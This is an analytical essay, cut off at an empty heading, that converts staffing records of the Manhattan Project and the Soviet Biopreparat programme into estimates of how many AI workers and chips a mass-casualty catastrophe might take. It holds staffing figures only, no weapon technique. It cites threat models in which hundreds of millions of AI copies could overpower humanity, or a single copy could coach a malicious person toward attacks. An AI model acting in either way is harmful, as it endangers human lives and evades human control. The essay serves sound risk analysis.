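# Headcounts of Historical Weapons Programmes as Benchmarks for AI Labour Needs

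## How a headcount becomes a number of AI workers

A headcount benchmark is an estimate of how much labour a project would need, based on the number of people who worked on a similar project in the past. In discussions of risk from artificial intelligence (AI), the similar projects are weapons programmes, which are among the few documented cases of organisations trying to acquire the means to kill people in large numbers. If a catastrophe takes the work of thousands of experts, an AI system would need to run many copies of itself at once, on a great deal of hardware, but if a few experts suffice, one model on a few chips might be enough. Old staffing records can therefore help show whether the danger lies only with whoever controls a large data centre or with anybody who can rent a little computing time.

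Writers on AI risk have worried both about vast numbers of AI workers and about a single one. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* assumes an AI of merely human ability that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer could do. It estimates that the developer could use the computing power that trained this system to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a workforce that might rival humanity even if no copy were more capable than a clever person. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes something similar in *The Adolescence of Technology*, with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. But he also worries that a single rented copy could give a malicious person of ordinary ability the expertise he lacks to carry out attacks that could kill millions, a smaller harm than the defeat of all humanity that Cold Takes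 discusses. "Catastrophe" is used loosely here for anything from thousands of deaths upwards.

The headcounts come from three programmes. The Manhattan Project was the American effort during the Second World War that built the first atomic bombs, which were used against Japan in 1945. Biopreparat was a nominally civilian organisation that the Soviet Union set up in the early 1970s. It ran a large part of the country's secret biological weapons programme, even though the Soviet government had signed the treaty banning such weapons. Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect, some of whose members had scientific training, that made the nerve agent sarin. In 1995 its members released it in the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds more, according to Amodei.

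### Four measures of staffing

There are at least four ways to measure the size of a programme's workforce, and they can give figures that differ several-fold for the same programme. Peak headcount is the largest number of people employed at one time. Cumulative headcount is the number of people who ever worked there. Person-years measure the amount of work done, with one person-year equal to one person working full time for a year. Skilled headcount includes scientists, engineers and trained technicians, but not construction, guard, clerical or service workers.

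A hypothetical programme shows how the measures can differ. Suppose it has 100 posts, 20 of them skilled, and keeps them all filled for four years. If nobody leaves, it employs 100 people both at its peak and in total, and they work 400 person-years, 80 of them skilled. If half the staff leave at the end of each of the first three years and the programme replaces them, the total rises to 250 people, but the peak and the amount of work stay the same. If 200 builders also work there for six months of the first year, the peak rises to 300 people, the total to 450 and the work to 500 person-years.

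| Invented programme | Peak headcount | Cumulative headcount | Person-years | Skilled person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No turnover | 100 | 100 | 400 | 80 |
| Half the staff replaced after each of the first three years | 100 | 250 | 400 | 80 |
| The same, plus 200 builders for six months | 300 | 450 | 500 | 80 |

The last column does not change. Anyone who took the cumulative headcount of 450 for the number of experts at work at one time would overestimate it by a factor of more than twenty, because no more than 20 skilled people ever worked on the same day.

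Real accounts of the Manhattan Project mix the measures in this way. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) points out that people usually cite the peak figure, which he thinks is a misleading answer to how many people the bomb took. He prefers the cumulative figure, which he estimates was about four times as large by the end of the war. That choice is sensible for his purpose, because all those people had a part in the bomb, but it is wrong for estimating labour, because three people who hold a job in succession do one job's worth of work. The cumulative figure may even overstate the number of people. Wellerstein notes in reply to a reader that hires need not be unique individuals, and somebody who quit and came back would count twice.

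The conversion requires a total in person-years, which a programme's records rarely state. One can calculate it by adding up the staff month by month, or estimate it by multiplying the average headcount by the duration. Using the peak headcount instead of the average can badly overstate the total. If a staff grows steadily from nothing to 100 over four years, it works 200 person-years, but multiplying the peak by the duration gives 400.

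Statistical offices have had to settle the same questions for ordinary research. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international handbook for statistics on research and development, recommends collecting both headcounts and full-time equivalents. A person's full-time equivalent is the hours they spent on research in a period, usually a year, divided by the hours people conventionally work in that period. A professor who spends a third of her working time on a project counts as one head and a third of a full-time equivalent. By convention, one person can count for at most one full-time equivalent in a year, regardless of overtime, but this limit does not apply to an AI copy.

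The skilled share is hard to determine because large programmes hire almost every kind of worker. According to its official history, the Manhattan District, the Army organisation that ran the bomb project, recruited people ranging from common labourers to Nobel Prize winners. Research statisticians have useful rules for classifying such staff. The OECD classifies people by the tasks they perform, so a technician by contract who does a researcher's work counts as a researcher, and a doctorate alone does not make someone a researcher. The European Union's statistical office, Eurostat (2026), excludes canteen, maintenance and security staff from research personnel. These categories fit a weapons programme only roughly. They include clerks who directly serve a research team, whom "skilled staff" leaves out, and they cover only research and development, so they omit the skilled engineers who keep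 a production plant running.

### From person-years to AI workers

Let W be the number of skilled person-years that a programme consumed. The number of AI workers that would have to be busy at the same time to supply the part an AI could do is then

N = W × s × d / T

Here s is the computer-doable share, the fraction of the skilled work that a person could do using only a computer. It includes calculation, planning and reading the literature, but not work at a laboratory bench or on a factory floor. W × s is therefore the work open to an AI, still in person-years. The factor d allows for labour lost to duplication and coordination, such as when several copies of the AI unknowingly solve the same problem. It equals 1 if no effort is wasted and 2 if half is. W already includes the human staff's meetings and false starts, so strictly d covers only what an AI workforce would lose beyond that.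 T is the number of years allowed, and dividing by it gives the number of workers needed throughout that period.

Take a programme of 1,000 skilled person-years, with 30 per cent of the work computer-doable, no loss to coordination and two years to finish:

N = 1,000 × 0.3 × 1 / 2 = 150 AI workers

Each term changes the answer proportionally. Allowing one year instead of two raises the answer to 300, and if half of that effort is also wasted, it rises to 600.

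The formula counts only the labour that AI can do. In the example, no AI at a computer can do the remaining 700 skilled person-years of work, which would occupy 350 skilled people for two years, besides any builders, guards and clerks. The 150 AI workers are therefore only part of the workforce the enterprise would need. The formula also treats workers and years as freely exchangeable, which is true only up to a point. By the formula, 109,500 workers could finish the AI's share of the example in a single day, but some work has to happen in order, and some has to wait on deliveries, buildings or experiments. Amodei makes the same reservation about his fast-running copies, whose pace the physical world may limit.

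### Workers, copies and chips

A further division turns workers into hardware:

Chips = N / k

The chips are H100-equivalents, a common unit of AI hardware equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, and k is the number of AI worker-equivalents that each one supports. The 150 workers in the example need 10 chips at k = 15 and 150 chips at k = 1. The higher value of k is close to what follows from an explicitly speculative estimate in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), and the lower is a more cautious figure for comparison. Both chip counts are small compared with the 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thought OpenAI had for running its models. Very small counts need some caution because k is an average over a busy system, and a large model needs several chips just to fit in memory.

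An AI worker-equivalent is enough running AI to do in a day what one skilled person does in a working day, on tasks the AI can do. A copy is one running instance of a model. People confuse the two, perhaps because a human worker is always one person. A copy can amount to more or less than one worker-equivalent. It can work all night and faster than a person, and so do the work of several people, but it can also take a great deal of effort to do what a person would do quickly.

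Estimates of how many workers one running copy of an AI model equals can differ about thirtyfold, depending on whether they are based on human thinking or finished tasks. Both can be worked out from Epoch AI's figures in tokens, the words or pieces of words that models read and write. If a person thinks at about 380 words a minute for eight hours, that comes to some 240,000 tokens a day. On software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person one hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens a second. A copy running at that speed around the clock produces about 3 million tokens a day, which equals nearly 13 workers when measured by human thinking and between 0.4 and 4 when measured by finished software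 tasks. Epoch AI does not combine these figures, and the speed comes from an exercise with a different model, so the result is only an illustration.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a real example of this ambiguity. It reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent is a copy that carries out tasks by itself. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* observed, this figure measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a mistake adds a full agent-workday to the total. The figure therefore does not mean that OpenAI gained the equivalent of three extra researchers for each one on the payroll. OpenAI also found that over half of the agents' successes on tasks worth four to eight hours of human time involved at least one human intervention, so some of that output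 should be credited to the people who stepped in.

For the same reason, the 150 workers in the example could be 150 copies that each do one person's work in a day, or 10 copies that work fifteen times as fast. The formula gives the same N for both arrangements, but they would suit different work. Ten fast copies need less coordination, and they finish a chain of reasoning sooner when each step depends on the one before. They gain much less when each step must wait for a result from the physical world. Epoch AI concedes that its own estimate glosses over how fast the systems run.

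### What the conversion takes for granted

The arithmetic assumes that past staffing shows what was needed and that AI labour can replace human labour, but both assumptions are open to serious doubt.

Staffing records show how many people a programme used. If it succeeded, that many were enough in those conditions, but fewer might have been enough too. W will be too high if a government in a hurry paid for several approaches at once, or built for mass production when a single weapon would have served its purpose. W will be too low if the headcount leaves out people whose work was needed. One reader of Wellerstein's article objected that counting only the direct employees is like counting an army by its combat soldiers, since suppliers and transport workers also contributed to the bomb. A failed programme is even harder to use, because it may have had too few people, or people who were badly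 chosen and badly led. Changes in technology can also make old headcounts misleading. Amodei quotes an essay written 25 years earlier by Bill Joy, who held that nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and protected information, and that chemical and biological programmes had tended to be large undertakings. Joy expected newer technologies to put great destruction within reach of small groups. If he was right, the old headcounts overstate how many people it would take to cause a catastrophe now.

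The assumption about replacement can fail however much hardware is available. The share s describes work that a capable person could do from a computer, but a given model may not be able to do that work. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that people could do many tasks that AI systems could not, however much computing power the systems used. If one copy of a model can't do a task for this reason, ten thousand copies can't either, and N is meaningless for that task. Cold Takes avoids this problem by supposing an AI that can do any remote worker's job. That is a fair way to explore a possible future, but the same ability can't be assumed of a particular model.

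Amodei's worry about the single rented copy challenges the formula from the opposite direction. He compares the help he fears to technical support, in which an expert talks an untrained person through a long process over weeks or months and fixes whatever goes wrong. That person lacks expertise, and the amount of labour matters little. A full-time adviser is N = 1, whatever W was for past programmes. We cannot tell from a headcount whether such advice can replace tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and by working with others and that written instructions do not convey.

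## Personnel records: the Manhattan Project

The Army's history of the bomb project, compiled after the war, has a volume on personnel with a table of monthly employment from April 1944 to December 1946. Employment peaked in June 1944, when the Manhattan District's contractors, the companies and universities that did most of the hiring, employed 125,310 people. Of these, 84,547 worked on construction and 40,763 in plant operation and research. The usual figure of about 125,000 comes from this total.

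The same volume charts the contractors' total hires and departures through the end of 1946, which Wellerstein read as about 610,000 and more than 560,000. If both readings are right, up to 50,000 people were still on the payroll then. The monthly table gives 41,060, which is close enough for numbers read off a bar chart. Among popular accounts, the National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* puts the workforce at well over 600,000, while its *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* puts it at more than 500,000 over five years. Different closing dates could explain the gap, since the contractors kept hiring after the war.

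### From 610,000 hires to 485,000

Wellerstein estimated that the project had employed about 485,000 people by August 1945, when the United States dropped the bombs, and suggested half a million as a round figure. He had no count of hires for that date, so he worked from monthly headcounts, some of which he estimated from a graph. He assumed that the project had to replace a fixed share of its workforce every month, and chose the share, about 17 per cent, that brought total hires by the end of 1946 close to 610,000. He then subtracted the people who joined after August 1945.

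The 17 per cent is an average over very different groups. In the spring of 1944, about 20 per cent of construction workers at Hanford, in Washington State, left each month. The rate was 17 per cent for construction workers at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, but 6.6 per cent for the staff who ran one of its plants in early 1945. Wellerstein acknowledged that the rate also varied a good deal over time, but found it encouraging that the share he needed was close to the average for the two largest sites. At 17 per cent a month, the average job lasted about six months.

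He does not state his formula, but his totals fit one in which each month's hires equal 17 per cent of that month's headcount. The monthly headcounts from September 1945 to December 1946 add up to 758,811, and 17 per cent of that is 129,000, close to the 125,000 hires he subtracted. If he used this formula, 485,000 is probably somewhat low. The project had to fill new posts as well as vacated ones while it was growing, but could leave vacancies empty once it was shrinking, so more of the hiring must have happened before August 1945 than the formula gives. If we treat the fixed share as the rate at which people left, rather than the rate at which they were replaced, we calculate a total of about 540,000.

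### How much work the project took

None of these totals measures labour, but we can estimate it in person-years from the monthly table. By our own calculation, the headcounts from April 1944 to August 1945 add up to 1,871,814 person-months, or about 156,000 person-years. Construction took about 75,000 of these, and operation and research about 81,000.

For the twenty months before that, from August 1942 to March 1944, the volume has a graph but no table. If we assume that the workforce grew steadily from zero to the 121,639 people of April 1944, the average is about 60,800, which gives 101,000 person-years over the twenty months.

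This is probably too high, because the project started slowly. Stan Norris, a reader of Wellerstein's article, posted monthly spending figures from an official history under it. They show that the District spent $2 million in January 1943 and $69 million in January 1944. From April 1944 to August 1945 it spent $1,208 million, or about $645 per person-month. At that rate, the $531 million it spent from September 1942 to March 1944 would correspond to about 69,000 person-years. This second estimate could be wrong in either direction, because spending on land and machinery may not have risen in step with the payroll.

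| Period | Basis | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| August 1942 to March 1944 | Spending, or steady growth | 69,000 to 101,000 |
| April to December 1944 | Monthly headcounts | 89,000 |
| January to August 1945 | Monthly headcounts | 67,000 |
| Total | | 225,000 to 257,000 |

Strike records offer a check that does not depend on headcounts. The District recorded the hours its contractors lost to work stoppages, both as a total and as a percentage of potential working time. Construction lost 374,867 hours, or 0.1 per cent, and operation and research lost 86,003 hours, or 0.028 per cent. These figures imply about 682 million hours of potential working time by the end of 1946. If people worked 48 hours a week for 50 weeks a year, that is 284,000 person-years. According to the monthly table, about 63,000 of these fall after August 1945, which leaves 221,000. An average week of 44 hours would leave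 247,000.

The true average is uncertain because builders at Hanford worked a 54-hour week for a time and overtime fell after the war. The check is therefore too imprecise to distinguish between the two ends of the range, but it makes an error of twofold or more unlikely. It also suggests that a person-year on the project contained more hours than a year of 40-hour weeks.

### Where people worked and what they did

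Most of the workforce was at Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, and Hanford, which produced plutonium. A much smaller site at Los Alamos, New Mexico, developed the bombs.

| Group | Highest count | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Construction, all sites | 90,000 | April 1944 |
| Construction, Oak Ridge | 46,600 | April 1944 |
| Construction, Hanford | about 43,800 | spring 1944 |
| Operation and research, all sites | 68,928 | May 1945 |
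| Operation of the electromagnetic plant, Oak Ridge | 22,500 | August 1945 |
| Los Alamos and related work, contractors' staff | about 2,000 at most | read from a graph |
| Enlisted soldiers, all sites | 4,976 | November 1945 |

These peaks fell at different times, so they should not be added together. Construction employment declined from the spring of 1944 as the plants neared completion, and employment in operation and research overtook it that November.

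From the strike records, we also estimate how the hours worked were divided among the sites. Oak Ridge accounted for about three-fifths of construction hours and Hanford for a third. Oak Ridge also accounted for about two-thirds of the hours spent on operation and research. Even a large error in the headcount for Los Alamos would therefore make little difference to the total.

Scientists and engineers are much harder to count, because the monthly table combines operation and research in a single column. The operating companies' wage lists show that this group included plant operators, draftsmen and chemical analysts, but also guards, firefighters, painters and common labourers. The table also has no separate column for administration.

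The figures for soldiers are better. The Army assigned technically qualified men to the Special Engineer Detachment, which lent them to laboratories and contractors. By the time of the first bombing, the District had individually selected more than 3,500 scientific and technical men for military service on the project. The Nuclear Museum puts the detachment's peak strength at only about 1,800 men, most of whom had no more than a bachelor's degree. The lower figure may refer to Los Alamos alone, where the District recorded 1,917 enlisted men in November 1945. With 108 officers and 236 enlisted women, the military staff there came to 2,261, although some were presumably guards, clerks and drivers.

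The Navy also lent the project more than 140 junior officers with training in engineering, chemistry or physics. Most of them went to the electromagnetic plant, because the company that ran it could not find enough trained civilians.

Skilled people were a small part of the workforce, but the project had great difficulty finding them. *The Manhattan Project*, an online history on the Atomic Archive site, reports that a shortage of staff, particularly physicists, hampered J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. The District thought many scientists' salary demands were excessive but met them because it believed the project could not succeed without these scientists. Skilled labour is the most relevant to the AI comparison, but the employment table contains the least information about it.

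### Which work a computer could do

More than half of all the person-years went to construction, and hardly any of that work could be done from a computer. Bricklayers and electricians had to be on site, as did many workers outside construction, such as machinists, glassblowers, cafeteria workers and laboratory chemists.

Plant operators are a less clear case. A 1945 photograph on the National Park Service's site shows one man sitting at a counter and another looking at dials in the control room of an Oak Ridge plant. Software could now do much of that job, but only in a plant with instruments and controls connected to a computer, so an AI model would not have replaced these operators in the plants as they stood.

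The best candidates for automation are theoretical physics, calculation, engineering design and drafting. Planning and purchasing would also qualify, and there was a great deal of both because the District's officers supervised several thousand contracts. Computers could also do much of the clerical work, which included handling about 61,000 applications to defer the military service of men whom the District's contractors wanted to keep. However, the formula for N excludes clerical work because it counts only skilled staff.

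These records can't give a value for s, the share of skilled work that a computer could do. The District counted people by site and broad type of work, but s depends on how those people divided their time among tasks. For example, a physicist at Los Alamos might calculate in the morning and adjust equipment in the afternoon.

### Why it took so many people

The project needed so many workers mainly because it had to produce its material on an industrial scale. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the District operated in many ways like any large construction company. It prepared sites, let contracts, hired staff and built housing. By the end of the war it had spent about $2.2 billion, mostly on plants and towns in three states, but also on research in university laboratories. Anyone who could have obtained the material ready-made would have needed only a fraction of this workforce.

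The project also pursued several routes at once, because nobody knew which would work. Oak Ridge used three methods of enriching uranium, each with its own plant, while Hanford made plutonium. The official Army history from the Office of the Chief of Military History (1985) covers each of the four routes in a separate chapter. A project that knew the best route in advance could have done without some of these plants and the people who built and ran them. But dividing the headcount by four would not reliably estimate the labour needed for one route, because the plants differed greatly in size and the project used the output of more than one.

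Haste also increased the headcount. Wellerstein points out that the project went from little more than theory to its peak workforce in 22 months. The District had priority in recruiting scarce workers anywhere in the country. When it was short of 2,500 electricians in June 1944, it arranged for other employers to lend theirs for 90 days at a time. When it needed 190 machinists and toolmakers later that year, it sent out recruiting teams who could take men from other war work over their employers' protests, and they found the men within a month. A slower programme might have had a smaller peak, although it would not necessarily have needed fewer person-years.

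Because the sites were remote, the Army built housing for workers at Oak Ridge and Hanford, along with recreation halls, shops and nursery schools, all of which needed staff. The District's list of Tennessee employers it helped with draft deferments includes a county school system, a bus line and a Chevrolet dealer. An AI workforce would not have to replace anything these people did, because their jobs existed to serve the other people there.

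Living conditions affected the labour supply as well. In August 1943 the company in charge at Hanford cut the working week from 58 hours to 48, against the advice of General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project. More skilled tradesmen began to leave. The following month Groves ordered a 54-hour week, and the District found that the extra pay kept workers and attracted new ones. High turnover, which raised the cumulative headcount, had much more to do with wages and boredom than with the difficulty of making a bomb.

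### Who is missing from the count

The peak figure covers construction contractors and those supply, operating and research contractors who worked for a fixed fee. It seems to leave out most of the people who made components or materials under ordinary purchase contracts. There must have been many, since the District helped more than 300 companies, universities and other bodies with draft deferments, in 31 states, the District of Columbia and Canada. For some manufacturers the bomb project was only a small part of their business, so counting their whole payroll would be as misleading as leaving them out. The project also bought ore abroad, and the miners do not appear in the table.

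The contractors' figures also exclude most soldiers and government civilian employees. Some soldiers worked for contractors, and it is unclear from the records where they were counted. The omission is small for the project as a whole, since fewer than 5,000 enlisted personnel served at any one time. It matters much more at Los Alamos, which had about as many soldiers as civilians. The personnel volume's narrative excludes Los Alamos, which the District covered in separate volumes, including one by Edith Truslow, an Army officer who had served there.

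The Manhattan District's employment graph also leaves out earlier research, because it starts when the Army established the District in August 1942. A government committee on uranium had been at work since October 1939, and the American Institute of Physics guide *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations* lists several bodies that followed it. The Army did not take over all the research at once. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a reorganisation in 1942 left university research and pilot-plant studies with a civilian body called S-1, which had a budget of about $30 million, compared with $54 million for the Army's share of the work.

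Whether to include these early years depends on the purpose of the count. The Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* argues that treating the first studies of fission as part of the project obscures a distinct change of direction in late 1942, when the aim became to produce weapons. That is a good reason to start the count in 1942 for a history of the production programme, but it is less convincing for an estimate of expert labour, because the later staff relied on the earlier researchers' findings. An AI workforce today would get much of this knowledge from the published literature and would not have to repeat the work.

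### Three figures for the project

The records support three estimates of the workforce, depending on whom we count. We calculated the person-years ourselves, and all three estimates run to August 1945.

| Who counts | People at the peak | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the contractors' payrolls | 125,310 | 225,000 to 257,000 |
| Skilled staff | about 17,000, if they were a quarter of operation and research | about 25,000 on the same assumption |
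| Research core at Los Alamos | 2,000 to 4,000 | 2,500 to 5,000 |

The figure for everyone is the most reliable. In cumulative terms it corresponds to Wellerstein's 485,000 hires, or perhaps somewhat more.

The figure for skilled staff is much less reliable, because it assumes that a quarter of the workers in operation and research were scientists, engineers or trained technicians. No record gives the actual proportion, and the category also includes guards, firefighters and labourers. It employed nearly 69,000 people at its peak and took at least 100,000 person-years in total, if its share of the workforce before April 1944 was the same as in that month. A skilled share of a tenth would give about 10,000 person-years, and a share of half would give about 50,000. Some of the engineers who designed the plants were probably counted under construction, which would raise the skilled total a little.

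The lower estimate for the research core uses Wellerstein's reading of about 2,000 contractors' staff at Los Alamos, and the higher one adds roughly the same number of soldiers. Both assume that the staff grew steadily from the laboratory's start in March 1943 to August 1945. They include support staff, which makes them generous, but they leave out the university laboratories in Chicago, New York and Berkeley, which did much of the research behind the production plants.

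The research core at Los Alamos accounts for only about 1 or 2 per cent of the project's person-years. Los Alamos depended on Oak Ridge and Hanford for its fissile material, so its headcount is a fair benchmark only for a group that already has the material or can get it from somebody else. The Nth Country Experiment, a later American test of how few physicists could design a bomb, also concerned only the research part of the work.

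## Testimony and interviews: the Soviet Biopreparat programme

Monthly employment figures survive for the Manhattan District, but no such record of the Soviet biological weapons programme is public. Most of what outsiders know about the programme's size comes from people who worked in it. Its best-known part was Biopreparat, which produced medicines and vaccines and provided cover for weapons work. The Federation of American Scientists' web page *Biopreparat* dates the organisation's founding to 1973.

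*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) divides the Soviet programme into two generations. The first began in about 1928 and used organisms found in nature. By the late 1960s it was small compared with the nuclear, chemical and missile programmes, and one scientist who later worked at Biopreparat claimed that it achieved so little that the military considered closing it. The second began in about 1972, after the leadership decided to apply the new techniques of genetic engineering, and Biopreparat was created for it.

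Biopreparat was one of several employers in the Soviet programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), a statement to the US Congress, lists Biopreparat and the facilities of the ministries of defence, agriculture and health as the four main components. The defence ministry had its own closed institutes, and a directorate of its General Staff was in charge of the whole programme. The agriculture ministry worked on diseases of crops and livestock. The Academy of Sciences and the KGB also did some research.

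### Why the figures depend on witnesses

According to Raymond Zilinskas, all the official documents from the time about the offensive programme remain classified. The officers and officials who ran it have spoken about it only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the programme, as FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes in its summary of a history by Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas.

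The available accounts therefore come almost entirely from Biopreparat's own scientists and administrators. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, its first deputy director, left for the United States in 1992. Others stayed in Russia and later published memoirs or gave interviews. Leitenberg and Zilinskas spent about a decade on their history of the programme and interviewed about a dozen of its scientists, along with dozens of other people. In 2006 they also obtained some Communist Party documents from 1986 to 1992. In his statement to Congress, Leitenberg uses these documents as evidence of what Soviet leaders knew and decided, but gives no headcount.

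### The competing estimates

Most published figures trace back to Alibek. Alibek (1998), in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, told Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees at 40 facilities. He said that Biopreparat had over half of the programme's staff, and that more than 60,000 people were involved in the whole programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Alibek (1999), in *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*, repeated these numbers but added a small but important qualification, that the 60,000 were involved "to varying degrees".

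The arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker gave higher figures in *Bioweapons from Russia*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology. He cited Alibek for a total of about 70,000 people, including 40,000 at Biopreparat. Tucker had interviewed Alibek in 1998 for another article on the programme's scale and capabilities, *Biological weapons in the former Soviet Union* (Tucker, 1999). *Toxic Archipelago* (Smithson, 1999) put the total at roughly 65,000.

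Pasechnik's figure was much lower. According to his Guardian obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001), he described Biopreparat as a network that employed several thousand scientists and technicians to develop weapons.

| Source | Who counts | People |
|---|---|---|
| Alibek, testimony | Biopreparat employees under him | about 32,000 |
| Alibek, testimony | Everyone involved "to varying degrees" | over 60,000 |
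| Alibek, cited in Issues in Science and Technology | Whole Soviet programme | about 70,000 |
| The same article | Biopreparat | about 40,000 |
| The same article | Biopreparat's scientists and engineers | about 9,000 |
| The same article | Five defence ministry institutes | about 15,000 |
| The same article | Agriculture ministry | about 10,000 |
| Smithson | Whole Soviet programme | about 65,000 |
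| FAS | Network of 20 to 30 military and civilian laboratories | 25,000 to 32,000 |
| FAS | Further staff in defence ministry laboratories | about 10,000 |
| FAS | Scientists expert in deadly pathogens | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Pasechnik, cited by Wright | Biopreparat scientists and technicians developing weapons | several thousand |

All of these seem to be numbers of people employed at one time, so they are closer to a peak headcount than a cumulative one.

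### How much of the disagreement is about scope

Smithson's total of 65,000 can be reconciled with Tucker's 70,000. She gives 40,000 people for Biopreparat, 15,000 for the military facilities and 10,000 for work on plant and animal diseases. Tucker's article gives the same three figures but also mentions the Academy of Sciences, the health ministry and other state bodies, which together employed about 5,000 people if his total is right.

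The gap between Tucker and FAS is harder to explain. FAS's two staff figures add up to 42,000 at most, 28,000 below Tucker's total. About 15,000 of the difference probably comes from the agriculture ministry and the smaller employers, which FAS does not mention. The remaining 13,000 is a real disagreement over the number of staff at Biopreparat (8,000) and the defence ministry (5,000). This assumes that FAS's network of laboratories is roughly Biopreparat, although FAS describes the network as both military and civilian.

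Two different headcounts for Biopreparat are attributed to Alibek, 40,000 and the 32,000 that he twice gave Congress. He may have had different dates in mind, or included affiliated organisations in only one of the figures. There is no good reason to prefer 40,000 to 32,000, so the range has to include both.

FAS also cites estimates of more than 40,000 workers, including 9,000 scientists, at 47 or more sites. These figures are so close to Tucker's that they probably have the same origin. Tucker, for instance, counts 47 facilities outside the military.

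Some of the apparent disagreement comes from loose use of the word "scientist". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* (2007), Alibek told US intelligence agencies that the Soviet Union had devoted at least 30,000 scientists to biological weapons. That is more than three times the 9,000 scientists and engineers in Tucker's article, but close to Biopreparat's entire payroll, so somebody probably called all the employees scientists. Tucker's article may do the same with the agriculture ministry. It gives a figure of about 10,000 scientists there, while Smithson says only that the Soviets put 10,000 people to work there.

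Leitenberg's count of facilities suggests another problem of scope. He finds 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities across all four components of the programme, plus a test site. Alibek counted 40 in Biopreparat alone. If both are right, the three ministries together had no more than ten, which seems too few, since Tucker counts five military institutes, not including any in agriculture or health. Leitenberg may have left out Biopreparat sites that did little weapons work, or the two men may have defined a facility differently. If Leitenberg did leave out such sites, Alibek's 32,000 would include many people who had almost nothing to do with weapons.

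### What the staff were doing

Biopreparat had both civilian and military customers. FAS reports that by the 1980s it was responsible for most of the Soviet Union's biotechnological production. It also says that the staff were split roughly evenly between work on new weapons and work on cures or antidotes. If the same split applied to the 9,000 scientists and engineers, about 4,500 of them worked on weapons. This would fit Pasechnik's "several thousand" fairly well, although his figure includes technicians.

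The split between offensive and defensive work can't have been very clean. Zilinskas writes that the Soviet Union ran the two programmes side by side, often in the same institutions. A researcher who studied how a pathogen responds to drugs might have contributed to both. Some defensive work also helped the weapons effort, since an army that plans to use a disease has to protect its own soldiers from it.

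Another large group worked at factories kept ready for war. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight plants that the government could have switched to weapons production within a year if it expected a major war with the United States. The headcount includes their staff because the programme wanted the capacity, but the plants did other work in peacetime, so most of the staff's hours probably went into ordinary products. The Manhattan Project's plant operators, in contrast, were producing material for bombs.

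Secrecy makes it even harder to say who worked on weapons. Two veterans of the programme, interviewed by Smithson in Moscow in 1999, said they had arrived on their first day not knowing they would handle dangerous pathogens. One institute director recalled that it took him about two years to realise his research was part of a weapons project. These people contributed labour, whatever they believed it was for, but their accounts show why "involved to varying degrees" describes the 60,000 better than Alibek's earlier wording.

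The programme's recruiters could be selective. They approached top graduates of medical and scientific schools and offered them further study at leading universities. Smithson was told that weapons institutes paid about 25 per cent more than the average Soviet salary, and that scientists who worked with dangerous pathogens earned about double. Biopreparat's 9,000 scientists and engineers may therefore have been more capable than the same number of people chosen at random from their professions.

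From the 1930s until 1964 the Soviet leadership backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and genetics research survived mainly where directors of physics and chemistry institutes hired geneticists under false pretences. According to Zilinskas, most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology in the early 1970s. Some of the labour in the second-generation programme must have gone into catching up with foreign science. An AI workforce would not have to repeat that work, or the early research on fission.

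Scientific politics also contributed to the programme's size. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, campaigned for a large programme based on genetic engineering. Several scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that he had no personal interest in weapons research and saw it as a way to gain political power and direct money to scientists he favoured. In a remark that may be apocryphal, he said that the Central Committee would refuse money for ten medicines but would fully support one weapon. If the scientists were right, the headcount partly reflects how much money Soviet biologists could get from the military budget, which may have been far more than the weapons required.

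### What the effort produced

Mass-casualty capability here means a state's ability to attack armies and cities in a major war. By this standard, the Soviet programme succeeded. Leitenberg reports that by 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them. Tucker similarly reports that it researched about 50 agents and made weapons from about a dozen.

However, the second generation added less to this total than its size would suggest. Zilinskas lists nine agents that the first generation had already turned into weapons. If the 13 include those nine, the much larger second generation added four in nearly two decades. It also improved production methods and created altered strains in the laboratory. Genetic engineering had been the main reason for the expansion, but according to Leitenberg, the stockpile in 1990 still consisted of strains that had not been genetically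 modified.

The programme also fell short of some claims about it. Leitenberg found no evidence to support others' reports of a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles. The delivery systems the Soviet military did produce could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. He and Zilinskas could not establish what the weapons were for or which countries they were meant to be used against, according to FAS's summary of their history of the programme.

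These results make the late-1980s headcount a poor estimate of the minimum labour needed for a biological mass-casualty capability. The Soviet Union already had such a capability before it founded Biopreparat, and Zilinskas describes the staff who maintained the older programme as a "relatively modest cadre", without saying how many there were. The headcount is a better guide to how much labour an ambitious state used in trying to improve weapons it already had. A good deal of that labour was wasted, which the scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes largely to how such programmes were organised and managed.

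### How far to trust the testimony

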